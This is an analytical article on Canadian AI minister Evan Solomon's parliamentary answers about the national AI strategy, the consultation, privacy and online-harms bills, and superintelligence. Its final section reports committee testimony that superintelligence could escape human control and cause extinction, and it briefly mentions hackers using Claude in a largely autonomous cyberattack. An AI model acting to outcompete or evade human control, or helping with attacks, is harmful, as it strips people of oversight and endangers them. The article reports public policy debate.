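# Evan Solomon in Parliament: his answers on AI in committee and Question Period

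## Solomon's appearances, the case he made, and the dispute over consultation

Evan Solomon is a former journalist who represents Toronto Centre in Canada's House of Commons. On 13 May 2025 he became the country's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, in Prime Minister Mark Carney's Liberal government. The House of Commons' *Roles* page also lists him, from the same day, as the minister responsible for the Federal Economic Development Agency for Southern Ontario, which funds businesses in the region.

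Solomon's largest task so far has been a national AI strategy to succeed the one Canada adopted in 2017. He and Carney launched it on 4 June 2026 as AI for all, which had been Solomon's slogan for months. Many of the questions members of Parliament asked him in committee, before and after the launch, were about the strategy and how he had developed it.

### How Parliament questions a minister

A standing committee is a permanent group of members that studies one policy area and questions ministers in timed turns. When Solomon came to the science committee on 2 February 2026, he had five minutes to open. One member from each party then had six minutes to question him, and a second, shorter round followed. Members control their own turns and can interrupt, repeat a question, or look up a claim and come back to it later in the hour. The Standing Committee on Science and Research's *Evidence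 Number 022* (2026) contains examples of each.

In Question Period, the daily session in which members put short oral questions to ministers, each question and answer is limited to about 35 seconds, and the Speaker does not rule on whether the answer addressed the question. Government members also ask questions. On 15 June 2026 John-Paul Danko, a Liberal from Hamilton, asked whether Solomon could "update the House" on the AI strategy. In openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #136 of the 45th Parliament, 1st session*, a copy of the official debates, Solomon thanks Danko for his "incredible advocacy", lists two measures that had been government policy for eleven days (a literacy program and 90,000 job placements for young people), and runs out of time mid-sentence.

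The Conservative Vincent Ho has questioned Solomon in both Question Period and committee. In Question Period, a few minutes after Danko's question, he asked about a bill of nearly $1 million for catering on the Prime Minister's flights, and Solomon replied with the May job figures. When Ho asked again, a different minister answered. In committee on 3 December 2025, Ho had five minutes to ask about Solomon's former employer, the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and got mostly plain answers (Standing Committee on Science and Research, *Evidence Number 020*, 2025). Solomon said he had resigned long before he ran for office and kept no financial interest. He said he had never recused himself over the old job. He also said he had since talked with Gerald Butts, once Justin Trudeau's principal secretary and now at Eurasia, and that nobody there had lobbied him.

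The committee transcripts are much better evidence than his Question Period answers of what Solomon knows and will commit to. AI was also a small part of his early work there. By late September 2025, the House of Commons website listed four answers from him, of which two were about the automotive industry and one was about AI.

Only Liberals, Conservatives and members of the Bloc Québécois, the Quebec sovereigntist party, question him in the three House committees. The New Democratic Party (NDP) is absent because it won seven seats in the April 2025 election, and House practice requires twelve for official recognition and committee seats. NDP members can still speak in Question Period, and one did on 15 June, about the Indian Act. With the NDP absent from committees and Conservatives mostly pressing Solomon on money, electricity and ownership, the demand for binding rules on AI came largely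 from one Bloc member per meeting.

| Date | Body | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2025 | House science committee | Study of artificial intelligence |
| 2 February 2026 | House science committee | His mandate as minister |
| 5 February 2026 | House ethics committee | Study of AI's challenges and its regulation |
| 14 April 2026 | Senate, sitting as a Committee of the Whole | Artificial intelligence |
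| 15 June 2026 | House industry committee | The new strategy, and a privacy bill he had tabled that day |

In a Committee of the Whole, the entire chamber questions one witness, in this case in ten-minute blocks that two or three senators shared. Solomon has no known committee appearances after 15 June, but he has kept talking about AI safety elsewhere. Jäger (2026) reported in *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’* that he said at a Vancouver press conference on 10 November that Ottawa shared the worry about developments at the frontier. Members may soon have a more regular place to ask him about AI safety. Legree (2026), in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda*, found interest from several parties in a standing committee on AI alone.

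### The case for "AI for all"

Solomon's argument starts from the gap between Canada's strength in AI research and its poor record of using the results. He often points out that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, three of the field's founders, each lead or anchor a national institute in Canada. But only about 12% of Canadian businesses have adopted AI, which he told senators makes the country a laggard among rich economies.

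He then gives an example of the gap's effects. In the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the transcript of his April appearance, he describes a pediatric cardiologist in Halifax, Robert Chen, whose patients include babies with heart murmurs. Most murmurs are harmless, but families can wait up to 17 months for a specialist to confirm this. Chen built an AI tool to pick out the urgent cases and thinks it could cut the wait to one month. Solomon argues that such a tool helps nobody if parents and doctors don't trust it enough to use it, because "citizens move at the speed of trust". He therefore considers privacy law and protection for children part of the growth plan, since growth depends on them.

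The argument that protection produces adoption is the best part of Solomon's case because it gives a minister whose job is to promote an industry his own reason to regulate it. But he did not address a limit of the argument. If protection matters because it produces adoption, the harms the public notices matter most, and he has less reason to act on a danger that only specialists can see.

In February Solomon arranged the program under three headings. "Build" meant computing power and data centres, so that Canadian firms would not become "a farm team for other economies". "Empower" covered skills, training and help for researchers who want to start companies. "Protect" covered a new privacy law and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the federal body that studies risks from advanced AI. By April he had reversed the order, putting "protect" first. He may have done so because attention had turned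 since February to the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and to what OpenAI had known about the shooter. In June the headings became trust, opportunity and sovereign control.

In this scheme, sovereignty is both an economic aim and a safety measure. The economic case is that a country that owns its AI companies and data centres keeps the jobs and does not pay rent to foreigners. But Solomon also told the ethics committee that "sovereignty is a form of safety", reasoning that Canadians are protected only where Canadian law applies, so sensitive data should sit on systems subject to it (Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence Number 026*, 2026). That seems right for privacy and for the risk that a foreign supplier cuts off service. Sovereignty does much less to ensure that an AI system behaves well, whoever owns it, and it depends on Canada having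 rules to apply.

In June, Solomon joked to the industry committee about "team pompom", the cheerleaders who think any regulation might hurt the economy, and "team pitchfork", who want to stop building altogether. The government, he said, was "team pragmatic". The Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 045* (2026) shows few members who fit either caricature. Most also took a middle position, which makes his easier to hold. Gabriel Ste-Marie of the Bloc said he found the policy very interesting on developing AI and getting businesses to use it, but complained that on oversight "there is nothing". Among the Conservatives, Raquel Dancho wanted more on cyber-defence and Kelly DeRidder wanted an operational plan. The Bloc's Luc Thériault came closest to "team pitchfork" in February, when he asked about pausing work on general-purpose systems that could outstrip human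 intelligence, but he had just called specialized AI promising for medicine and the economy.

Solomon answered DeRidder with programs and with targets that later committees can check. He wants 60% of businesses using AI by 2034 (he told Ste-Marie "50-plus per cent" at the same meeting) and 250,000 new jobs in five years. He also pointed to a $700 million fund that subsidizes computing power for smaller firms, but did not explain how the subsidy would multiply adoption by five.

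### One hour instead of two

Solomon's argument from trust invited questions about his own openness, and opposition members began with his availability to committees. On 3 December Maxime Blanchette-Joncas, the Bloc's member on the science committee, said that Solomon had refused six invitations from the ethics committee. When Solomon appeared there on 5 February, Thériault welcomed him "after 10 requests". The chair, the Conservative John Brassard, put the number at 11, perhaps because only one of them counted the invitation Solomon accepted.

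Two committees asked Solomon for two hours and got one. On 1 December the Conservative Tony Baldinelli moved that the industry and AI ministers each come to the science committee "for no less than two hours", according to the House of Commons' *Minutes of Proceedings*, and he later said the committee had agreed unanimously. Solomon gave it one hour on 2 February. Baldinelli, alluding to the minister's frequent use of the word "sprint", asked why he was "racing out the door". Solomon said he was delighted to be back but gave no reason. The chair, Salma Zahid, a Liberal, confirmed later in the meeting that Solomon had at first agreed to two hours. Three days later the same thing happened at the ethics committee. When Brassard asked him there whether he could stay, Solomon replied that his schedule said an hour and that he had other events.

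In Solomon's defence, a committee can request a minister's time but does not control his calendar, as Zahid pointed out. Solomon appeared before two committees in one week, and his associate deputy minister, Mark Schaan, stayed for the second hour both times. Members spent much of those second hours arguing about motions instead of questioning Schaan. At the ethics committee, this left about 20 minutes for officials.

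An official can't answer for a political choice, and a short appearance by the minister hurts the smallest party most. Blanchette-Joncas had ten and a half minutes with him on 2 February, split into three turns, and Thériault had eleven on 5 February. A minister who opens each answer with thanks and a list of programs can use up much of that time without evading any question.

### Who read the submissions, and who can

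The sharpest dispute of the winter was about the public consultation behind the strategy, a "national sprint" that ran through October 2025. Solomon chose a task force of 28 people from research, industry, labour and civil society, who had 30 days to produce reports. Anyone else could write in through a web portal, and about 11,300 submissions arrived. He called it the largest digital consultation in his department's history. ISED's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research (SRSR)* (2025), the industry department's briefing for his December appearance, set out questions and key messages on AI research, but the questions that caused trouble were about procedure.

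Officials built an AI tool, on a government system, to summarize the 11,300 submissions. On 2 February, Solomon presented this to Ho as a model of efficiency, saying it took about eight days to do work that would have taken eight or nine months. At the ethics committee, he put the estimate at eight to ten months. He also told the committee that he and his staff had personally read the 28 task force reports, and that the AI summaries "were not determinative".

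Less time was saved than it sounds. Eight months of reading from the start of November would have ended around July 2026. The strategy came out on 4 June, though Solomon had told the science committee to expect it in the first quarter. A manual analysis would still have delayed the launch, because drafting has to wait for the reading.

At the ethics committee, Thériault quoted a letter from 160 academics, lawyers, experts and civil society organizations, who said the process showed a "serious disregard" for known public concerns about AI. They objected to the "contrived urgency" of the deadline and to leading questions in the survey, and said the task force had no representatives of human rights or civil liberties groups. Baldinelli similarly complained that the task force had no seat for the electricity and nuclear bodies whose power the data centres would need. Thériault also worried that,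 because the portal accepted anonymous responses, someone could have flooded it with machine-written text, which a machine would then have summarized. He quoted Jonathan Roberge, a professor at Quebec's Institut national de la recherche scientifique, who compared this to a dog chewing its own tail.

Solomon answered that the public would want an AI minister to use the tools he promotes, that people as well as software had worked on the responses, and that he was still meeting stakeholders. Asked how many of the 160 he had met, he said he did not know who they were. In these answers, he did not address the missing human rights representatives or the wording of the survey.

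Solomon's reply that the original submissions were public would, if true, have largely answered the bias question, because anyone could compare them with the summary and see what the software dropped. But his statements about publication varied.

In December, Blanchette-Joncas asked about transparency, and Solomon said of the 11,300 submissions that "all of those will be made public as well". Moments later he referred to summaries of the feedback. On 2 February he announced that the task force reports and "the summaries" of the public's contributions had gone online that day. Blanchette-Joncas then asked whether it was correct that the submissions were online and anyone could look at them, and Solomon said "Yes". About twenty minutes later, Blanchette-Joncas, who had checked the website and found only a summary, told Solomon that his answer was not true. Solomon asked him to check the record: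 "I said the summaries would be online."

The record partly supports both men. Solomon did say summaries first, and a quick "yes" to a question through an interpreter is an easy slip. His later statements to the ethics committee are harder to excuse. He described "long, thoughtful responses from Canadians", said they were posted "so people can read them", and told Thériault, "You can read all of those responses." Another member had corrected him on this point three days earlier, and he had already told the science committee that the government was providing summaries and would not publish 11,000 names. The transcripts contain no indication that the department posted the full texts in between, so on the available evidence the 5 February statement was wrong.

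Meanwhile, at the end of Solomon's hour on 2 February, Blanchette-Joncas had moved that the committee order the department to hand over, within seven days, a complete list of participants and every submission in full. He lost his last two minutes with the minister, who left while the chair suspended the meeting so that members could read the motion. Taleeb Noormohamed, a Liberal, proposed 60 days and a condition that the documents comply with access-to-information law. Baldinelli countered with 30 days and no such condition, because a committee has its own right to demand papers. Noormohamed accepted the 30 days but was reluctant to drop the condition, since the papers included comments from some 11,000 private individuals. He also relayed a message that everything was now online and suggested that Blanchette-Joncas look at it before the committee went further.

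Privacy is a fair objection to publishing names, but a weak one to publishing the texts with names removed. Nobody proposed doing that, though it would have let outsiders test the AI summary. A list of names would not have settled the fear of foreign influence either, because some contributors did not give their names. Baldinelli, who is not a Liberal, eventually moved to adjourn the debate so that the committee could hear the waiting officials. Members agreed, and the motion went no further that day.

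The question of who had made submissions came up again on 15 June, when DeRidder told the industry committee that the department's own material showed submissions from Google, Tesla, Amazon and IBM. This implies that the department had by then disclosed at least some of the organizations that had written in. She asked how Solomon had made sure that Canadian voices shaped the strategy, and he talked about the task force and his round tables. She said he wasn't answering and asked again, and he defended hearing from foreign companies that invest and employ people in Canada. After the chair, Ben Carr, stopped the clock to let him finish, Solomon said, "We took consultation, not dictation."

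Solomon's answer is a reasonable defence of listening to IBM, which a government writing an AI strategy should do, but DeRidder had asked about the weight given to submissions. When software condenses 11,300 texts, someone has to decide whether a brief from Amazon counts for more than any other submission. Solomon did not say who decided this or how.

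## Whether Canada needs a law on AI itself

Canada had a draft general AI law before Solomon took office. Justin Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) on 16 June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27. AIDA would have made companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems assess and reduce the risks of harm and bias, keep records, and publish a description of each system. The minister could have ordered a company to stop using such a system if it posed a serious risk of imminent harm. As introduced, the bill left "high-impact" to be defined in later regulations. The bill died when prorogation ended the parliamentary session on 6 January 2025, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. That left Canada with no broad federal law on AI, according to Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36*.

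### The Bloc's case for binding rules

On 2 February Blanchette-Joncas compared Solomon to a driver who wanted the most powerful engine in his car but had no brakes. He said Canada had no legislative framework for AI and relied on voluntary mechanisms. Solomon replied that he was finishing a new privacy bill and that, in the meantime, "it is not a void". He was apparently referring to the existing federal privacy law, PIPEDA, which is about 26 years old and doesn't specifically address AI. When Blanchette-Joncas asked for the title of the act that governed AI, Solomon said he hadn't tabled it yet.

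Schaan, the associate deputy minister, gave a fuller answer after Solomon had left. He listed federal and provincial privacy laws, health legislation, the banking regulator's guidelines and transport law, and said there weren't really any areas without laws. Blanchette-Joncas then asked whether the government could immediately suspend a dangerous AI system if one appeared the next morning. Schaan said it depends on the type of harm and the sector, according to the transcript of the Standing Committee on Science and Research.

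That candid answer is also the Bloc's best evidence. A banking regulator can act on a bank's lending model, and Health Canada can act on a medical device, but no one is clearly responsible for a general-purpose system. AIDA's stop order could have filled part of this gap if the regulations had classed the system as high-impact.

Ste-Marie, who found "nothing" on oversight in the new strategy, made the Bloc's case in more detail on 15 June. His questions and the replies below are from the transcript of the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology.

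| Ste-Marie's question | Solomon's reply | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Will you introduce an AI bill like part 3 of C-27? | Targets for jobs and adoption, and "almost 50 action items" | No |
| How will you protect creators whose works AI models use? | $50 million for creators who use AI and a culture advisory group; later, that Marc Miller is handling copyright | Partly |
| How will you protect citizens' data when government uses AI? | The privacy bill; when asked again, Treasury Board rules and a public register | Yes, at the second attempt |
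| Does the strategy protect workers who use AI software? | Training, and a labour advisory council that will meet him at least twice a year | No |
| Why does it not mention an international treaty? | Technology alliances with Germany and others | No |
| Why does it not seek regulatory harmonization with Europe? | The same alliances | No |
| Why does it not mention ethics in developing generative AI? | The difference between generative and agentic AI, privacy rules, and the voluntary code | Partly |

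The first question needed only a yes or a no. Solomon said he was trying to make sure he was answering the right question, then read out targets. He had tabled the privacy bill that afternoon, and it contains nothing like AIDA, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. Answering no and explaining why would have been defensible.

On copyright, money for artists who use AI does not help a writer whose books a company has copied to train a model. When Ste-Marie pressed him, Solomon said that Miller, the culture minister, was working on the problem, that cases were before the courts, and that the principle of proper compensation "remains in place". He did not answer the question in dispute, which is whether a company needs permission to train on a Canadian's work.

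He could have given better answers on two of the other points. Ste-Marie mentioned a guide that Quebec's labour minister had issued that day, which covers the use of AI to spy on workers. Solomon didn't mention that his own privacy bill applies to some employees' personal information, as Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) explains. He had said more about Europe in April, when Senator Raymonde Saint-Germain asked how new agreements with the European Union might shape Canada's oversight of AI. He told her the Europeans were worried that their safety rules had constrained innovation too much and were talking about rolling them back a bit. I suspect that is why the strategy doesn't mention harmonization.

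### What the Conservatives want, and fear

Conservatives have attacked Solomon from both directions. In the Senate's Question Period on 26 June 2025, Yonah Martin, the deputy leader of the opposition, cited a newspaper column that portrayed Solomon as a cheerleader for AI corporations. She asked when the government would start enforcing "strong, transparent rules". Marc Gold, answering for the government, spoke of finding the right balance. The opposition then asked for a published timeline for privacy, security and environmental rules, but Gold gave no dates (Senate of Canada, *Artificial Intelligence Regulations*, 2025).

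In the House committees, Conservatives were more worried about what a regulator would do with its powers. On 5 February, after Solomon left the ethics committee, Shuvaloy Majumdar asked officials how Canada could set binding "red lines" against authoritarian uses of AI while rejecting European-style precautionary regulation, which he said kills innovation. He distrusted frameworks from the United Nations and other bodies where, he said, China or Russia has a veto. He also warned that watermarking rules, which require labels on AI-made content, could turn into censorship in advance unless free speech was very strongly protected.

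Majumdar is hard to place on a scale from less regulation to more. He called the field "largely ungoverned", which is close to Blanchette-Joncas's complaint, and he asked for prohibitions with legal force. Schaan responded by citing safety research, technical standards, the voluntary code and sector rules, but did not address the prohibitions.

The strategy promised every post-secondary student a "trusted" AI agent, and Michael Guglielmin asked who would decide which agents deserved trust. Solomon pointed to the digital safety commission that his government's June bills would set up, and said officials would also consult the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Guglielmin also asked whether the government would have "editorial or content authority" over the agents through the new commissioner. Solomon talked about privacy compliance and enforcement in response.

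Guglielmin saw a pattern in the government's earlier internet laws. He said Bill C-11, on online streaming, gave a regulator authority over what Canadians see online, and Bill C-18, on online news, reduced the supply of news the government had promised to expand. He also asked what a government-directed agent would add when free ones already exist. Solomon replied that free tools can start charging, that some are unsafe with personal data, and that students without money should have the same access as everyone else.

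These are decent reasons to provide a tool, and nothing Solomon described amounts to control over students' political reading. But Guglielmin had asked him about editorial authority, and he never ruled it out. The commission will also have some power over content. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, users unhappy with a platform's response could ask the commission to make certain content inaccessible. Published criteria and a choice of several approved agents would meet much of Guglielmin's objection. Solomon offered neither, though he said the plan was still in development.

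The parties came closest to agreement over Bill C-16, a justice bill that would make it a crime to share sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Michael Barrett told Solomon on 5 February that Conservatives supported that measure and mandatory reporting of child sexual abuse material. They opposed another part, which would let judges depart from mandatory prison sentences for some serious crimes. Barrett proposed splitting the bill so that the House could pass the agreed parts, probably unanimously.

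Solomon thanked him, said he couldn't negotiate for the justice minister, Sean Fraser, and promised to pass the offer on. The split would have suited the Conservatives, since the sentencing measures would be easier to oppose on their own. It would also have been the fastest way to get the deepfake offence into law. In April Solomon told senators he still hoped the bill would pass.

### The government's alternative to an AI law

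Schaan made the government's case more clearly than Solomon did. In the transcript of the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, he tells Majumdar that people assume good outcomes require a general AI law, and calls this "an open debate". He argued that existing regulators can do a lot. Medical device examiners can learn to judge the safety of a device that contains AI, and privacy law can entitle people to know which of their personal details an automated system used in a decision about them. Schaan knows the general-law approach well. He told Thériault at the same meeting that he had developed Canada's first regulatory approach to AI, presumably meaning AIDA.

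A technology lawyer gave the industry committee a more detailed argument against AI-specific law shortly before Solomon's June appearance. Sookman (2026), in *AI Regulation in Canada*, argues that because Canada is a small market, foreign companies will launch products elsewhere first if its rules are unusual. AI products also depend on contracts in which model developers, software firms, consultants and customers agree on who bears which legal risk. Sookman had seen these negotiations drag on, and sometimes stop, because of specific laws or merely prospective ones like AIDA. He would have the bodies that already know each sector regulate uses of AI instead of the technology.

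But Sookman rejects Solomon's main argument for protection, that regulation builds trust and trust drives adoption. He says lawyers have taken up AI even though it is well known to produce made-up facts, and that the European Union's rules have not given it a measurable lead in adoption. If he is right, Solomon should instead defend his bills as a way to prevent harm, which seems to me the sounder argument anyway.

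Sookman also makes an exception for increasingly autonomous frontier systems that may pose catastrophic risks, and for AI that controls critical infrastructure. He points to California, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report critical incidents. His argument about delayed launches is weak here, because the few companies concerned already have to comply with California's law, and a narrow Canadian law on the same lines would require little more of them. Solomon did not consider this middle course between AIDA and no AI law in his answers to Ste-Marie.

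For now, Canada has a voluntary code for companies that build or use generative AI. Solomon told senators in April that 48 organizations, including IBM, Telus and Cohere, had signed it, and that it covers safety, transparency, fairness and oversight. Schaan said it reassures customers and commits signatories to practices such as red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Companies that dislike these commitments can decline to sign. The government has given up on voluntary action against online harms. Its *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* justifies that legislation partly on the ground that voluntary measures have not kept pace with those harms.

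Senator David Arnot asked Solomon whether Canada would have clear, uniform and enforceable standards or continue to let some sectors define their own. Solomon, who had been disappointed by OpenAI's account of its safety protocols after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, said the government would "not rely simply on self-regulation". According to the Senate of Canada transcript, he then said he had to wait for the AI Safety Institute's assessment of OpenAI, because good law needs good information. Senator Chantal Petitclerc contrasted Canada with the European Union, whose AI law has specific duties to protect children, and asked what he was doing "right now". He named the deepfake bill, which was not yet in force, and planned bills on privacy and online harms, which had not yet been introduced.

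### What the two June bills would do

Both the AI strategy and the privacy bill arrived later than Solomon had led members to expect. He had promised the strategy for the first quarter of 2026, and it was about nine weeks late. He made a softer commitment on the privacy bill, which he had said he would not rush. On 2 February he said he hoped to table it "in this quarter", and it came on 15 June, about eleven weeks after the quarter ended.

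The privacy bill, C-36, is the third attempt in six years to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules (Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) traces the history). Like PIPEDA, it relies mainly on consent. It covers AI companies, as it does banks and shops, because they handle personal information. Solomon says companies would have to treat children's data as sensitive, delete material, including deepfakes, on request, and be open about automated decisions on matters such as mortgages and jobs. They would also have to assess the privacy risks before sending data abroad. Fines could reach $25 million or 5% of global revenue, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

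Kelly DeRidder, who had not been briefed on a bill tabled that day, asked Solomon whether it put the onus on industry to protect Canadians' data. He said no, because businesses would have clear rules. But he had just explained that companies would write their own privacy assessments, which the regulator could ask to see if someone complained. That does put the first responsibility on industry, as most privacy laws do.

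A bigger argument is about who would enforce the bill. Gowling WLG notes that a new commissioner would take over private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner, who is independent of the government. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, objects on its campaign page *Fix Bill C-36* that cabinet would appoint the new commission, which would report to Solomon, whose job includes attracting AI investors. Solomon defends the change by saying that one regulator with real enforcement powers would cover both privacy and online safety. That might well be more effective, but Solomon also says citizens "move at the speed of trust", which gives him a particular reason to keep the privacy regulator independent of him.

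Miller introduced the safe social media act, Bill C-34, on 10 June. It would temporarily bar children under 16 from having social media accounts. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), AI chatbots would have to intervene when a user is in crisis and could not pose as human. The new commission would issue guidelines on when a service should tell the RCMP, the federal police, about content that suggests someone is about to kill or seriously harm another person.

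Solomon had been cautious about such bans in April, when Senator Rodger Cuzner reminded him that a Liberal convention had just voted to keep under-16s off both social media and AI chatbots. Solomon worried about isolated rural and Indigenous children, and about a bullied trans child who finds a community only online, and he asked whether a ban would cover video games with chat functions. The bill sets an age limit for social media and duties for chatbots, but the video game question is still open. Miller told the heritage committee on 1 December that he was considering an amendment to include gaming platforms (Collins, 2026, *Miller considering amending C-34 to include video game platforms*).

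C-34 repeats one of AIDA's weaknesses. Future regulations will largely determine which chatbots and platforms it covers, according to Burnet, Duckworth & Palmer's *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons*. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, counts dozens of key issues that the government has left to regulations. One MP defended this by claiming that settling them all in the bill would take 1,500 pages, which Geist finds implausible.

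Neither bill replaces AIDA. C-34 aims to reduce harm from harmful content online, especially to children, according to its official summary on the Parliament of Canada website, and C-36 deals with personal information. A model that helped an attacker break into a power grid might involve neither harmful content online nor personal information. A developer could comply with both bills and still release a powerful model that nobody outside the company had tested for dangerous abilities.

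C-34 is much further along than C-36. The House debated C-34 in October, and the heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. On 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca wrote in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) that it expected the committee to change the bill. C-36 had not reached second-reading debate by late July, according to Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). Even if C-36 passes, Parliament Audit expects it to take effect only in about 2030, citing an estimate by Geist.

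### Chatbot Charlie and the government's own AI

The federal government does have rules for its own use of AI. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, sets requirements for automated decisions and issues guidance on generative AI. It also keeps a public register of federal AI uses, which listed about 413 by June. Solomon told Ste-Marie that these rules were quite rigorous and included requirements on human involvement and disclosure.

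Conservatives tested this with Charlie, a chatbot that the Canada Revenue Agency built to answer tax questions. On 2 February, Jagsharan Singh Mahal told Solomon that Charlie had cost $18 million and had answered two of the Auditor General's six questions correctly. He asked whether all government AI was wrong most of the time. Solomon said he didn't know the figures and that one should not draw conclusions from an anecdote. He was right not to generalize, because six questions are too few to measure even Charlie's error rate and provide no evidence about other systems. But as AI minister, he could have acknowledged that two out of six is a poor result for an $18 million tax chatbot.

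Three days later Barrett asked whether that level of accuracy was acceptable. Solomon said that Canadians expect the highest standards and referred to the Treasury Board's "rigorous regulations and rules", but he did not call Charlie's results unacceptable. He had already told Mahal that the tax agency is not subject to Treasury Board rules, and that those rules would have avoided such a situation. By his own account, then, the rules he cited did not apply to the chatbot Barrett was asking about.

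Barrett also wanted a guarantee that government AI systems would keep an audit trail. He pointed out that when officials decide something by email, a citizen can request the emails, but an AI system may leave only a printed result. Solomon said the government keeps all records "of business value" and discards transitory ones. He did not say whether an AI system's intermediate steps would count as records of business value or as transitory.

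## Superintelligence, cyberattacks and OpenAI

Neither of the June bills deals with the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. Luc Thériault had asked Solomon about it in his second turn at the ethics committee on 5 February.

### Five minutes on superintelligence

Thériault began by saying the committee's expert witnesses agreed that specialized AI is promising for medicine and economic growth. They also agreed, he said, that artificial general intelligence, which some companies say could surpass human intelligence, is a problem for now because its creators neither control nor understand it. He said Nobel laureates and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had warned that superintelligence poses risks to humanity, and he asked Solomon what he would do to manage it.

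Solomon answered by citing the three scientists he often names as evidence of Canada's strength in research. He said Hinton was concerned, Bengio was part of the country's safety institute, and Sutton had "a slightly different view". "There's not necessarily a lot of consensus," Solomon said, although he accepted that there were real questions. He wanted the government to be neither a cheerleader nor a doomsayer. He named the Canadian AI Safety Institute and a future law on privacy and data as measures before Thériault interrupted him, according to the transcript in the House of Commons' *Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* (2026).

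The institute at least studies the problem. A privacy law would do very little about a system that its own makers could not control.

Thériault replied that experts might disagree about how much time was left, but not about whether the risk existed. More than 350 people had signed a letter about it, including Hinton and Bengio. He compared the disagreement to Russian roulette in which nobody knows whether the gun holds one, two or three bullets.

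He then raised a large cyberattack from the previous autumn that AI had carried out with little human help, probably the espionage campaign in which hackers used Anthropic's Claude. He said Canada's strategies against cyberattacks all predated it and asked how the government was preparing for more. Solomon pointed to Bill C-8, a cybersecurity bill from the public safety minister, and urged members to support it. Then he talked about a program for Canadian quantum computing companies. Quantum computers may one day break the encryption that protects today's data, which is a real security problem but a different one from AI that finds and exploits weaknesses in ordinary software.

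With his time gone, Thériault asked whether Solomon recommended pausing the development of generative and general AI, and whether he would work with other countries on a structure to stop AI from overtaking humanity. Brassard, the chair, asked Solomon for almost a one-word answer. In a reply that Brassard put at 38 words, Solomon said the government had invested $50 million in the safety institute, which was working with Bengio, and that safety was "top of mind".

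Solomon neither backed nor rejected a pause, and he said nothing about other countries. He had only a few seconds to answer, which was enough time to say "no" but not to set out a position on a moratorium.

After Solomon left, Thériault tried again with Mark Schaan, asking whether the strategy would include work toward an international AI treaty, perhaps led by middle powers, since Canada could never match American spending. Schaan described the safety institute, an advisory council whose safety subcommittee includes Bengio, and the government's good relationship with LawZero, Bengio's new research organization. When Thériault asked what Canada was doing concretely, Schaan named an international network of safety institutes, in which Canada leads research on the risks of synthetic content, and a digital agreement with Germany that covers safety research. These are all ways of sharing research,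 and none would commit a country to hold back from building anything, which is what Thériault had asked about.

### How much the experts agree

On 1 December 2025, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who run the AI safety company Conjecture, had argued for a ban before the committee. In the House of Commons' *Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* (2025), Leahy argues that if AI can outcompete every human in science, business, persuasion and warfare, and people don't control it, it is hard to imagine a future that goes well. Engineers train such systems on huge amounts of data rather than writing them line by line, and cannot fully explain the result, so they cannot design in safety as they would with a nuclear reactor. Leahy wanted Canada to publicly recognize superintelligence as an extinction risk, prevent its development in the country, and begin negotiating an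 international ban.

The Conservative Gabriel Hardy objected that if Canada stops and others continue, Canada falls behind. Alfour began to answer that Canada would lose nothing by stopping, because no country could control a superintelligence and any country that built one would endanger itself. If he is right about control, this is a good reply to the fear of missing out. It doesn't help Canada if someone else builds the system anyway, which is why both men wanted an agreement between countries. Alfour also accepted that some ingredients, such as data centres, are economically valuable, and that no country should bear alone the cost of restricting them.

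Linda Lapointe, a Liberal, asked the witnesses how important public bodies like the Canadian AI Safety Institute were. Alfour said their work was important, but that tests had already produced worrying results and governments now needed to act on them. Two months later, Solomon relied mainly on the institute in his answers to the same committee, but he never addressed Alfour's point that measuring a danger does not reduce it.

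Thériault's best evidence of consensus was the letter. He seems to have meant the one-sentence statement from 2023 that Leahy had read to the committee, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both academics and the heads of leading AI companies signed it, so it is very hard to dismiss the danger as a fringe worry. But the signatures don't show how many people declined to sign, and the statement doesn't call for a pause.

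Thériault's claim that a consensus had emerged before the committee was less well supported. Hardy had said on 1 December that the witnesses' opinions ranged very widely and that some had been very positive about AI. The witnesses who wanted a ban were also connected through ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk. Leahy advises it, Alfour helped found it, and Andrea Miotti, whom Thériault quoted to Schaan in support of a ban, runs it. The committee also questioned a Mr. Tegmark on 2 February, according to openparliament.ca. This was presumably Max Tegmark, the physicist whose Future of Life Institute organized a 2023 letter calling for a pause.

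Solomon's description was more accurate than Thériault allowed. If anything, "slightly different" understates Sutton's disagreement with the other two, since Sutton has said that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and not fear it. But Solomon used the description to answer a question about measures, and disagreement among experts is not a reason to have none. Governments prepare for floods and epidemics before experts agree on when they will come. Since two of the three scientists he described were worried, Solomon needed either a plan or an argument that the risk was too small to need one.

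Schaan made the same point, citing a report by Bengio as concluding that there was no consensus on the future of AI and that governments and societies would determine its path. If the path depends on governments, Thériault was right to ask what Canada's government intends to do.

### Cyber-defence and access to Mythos

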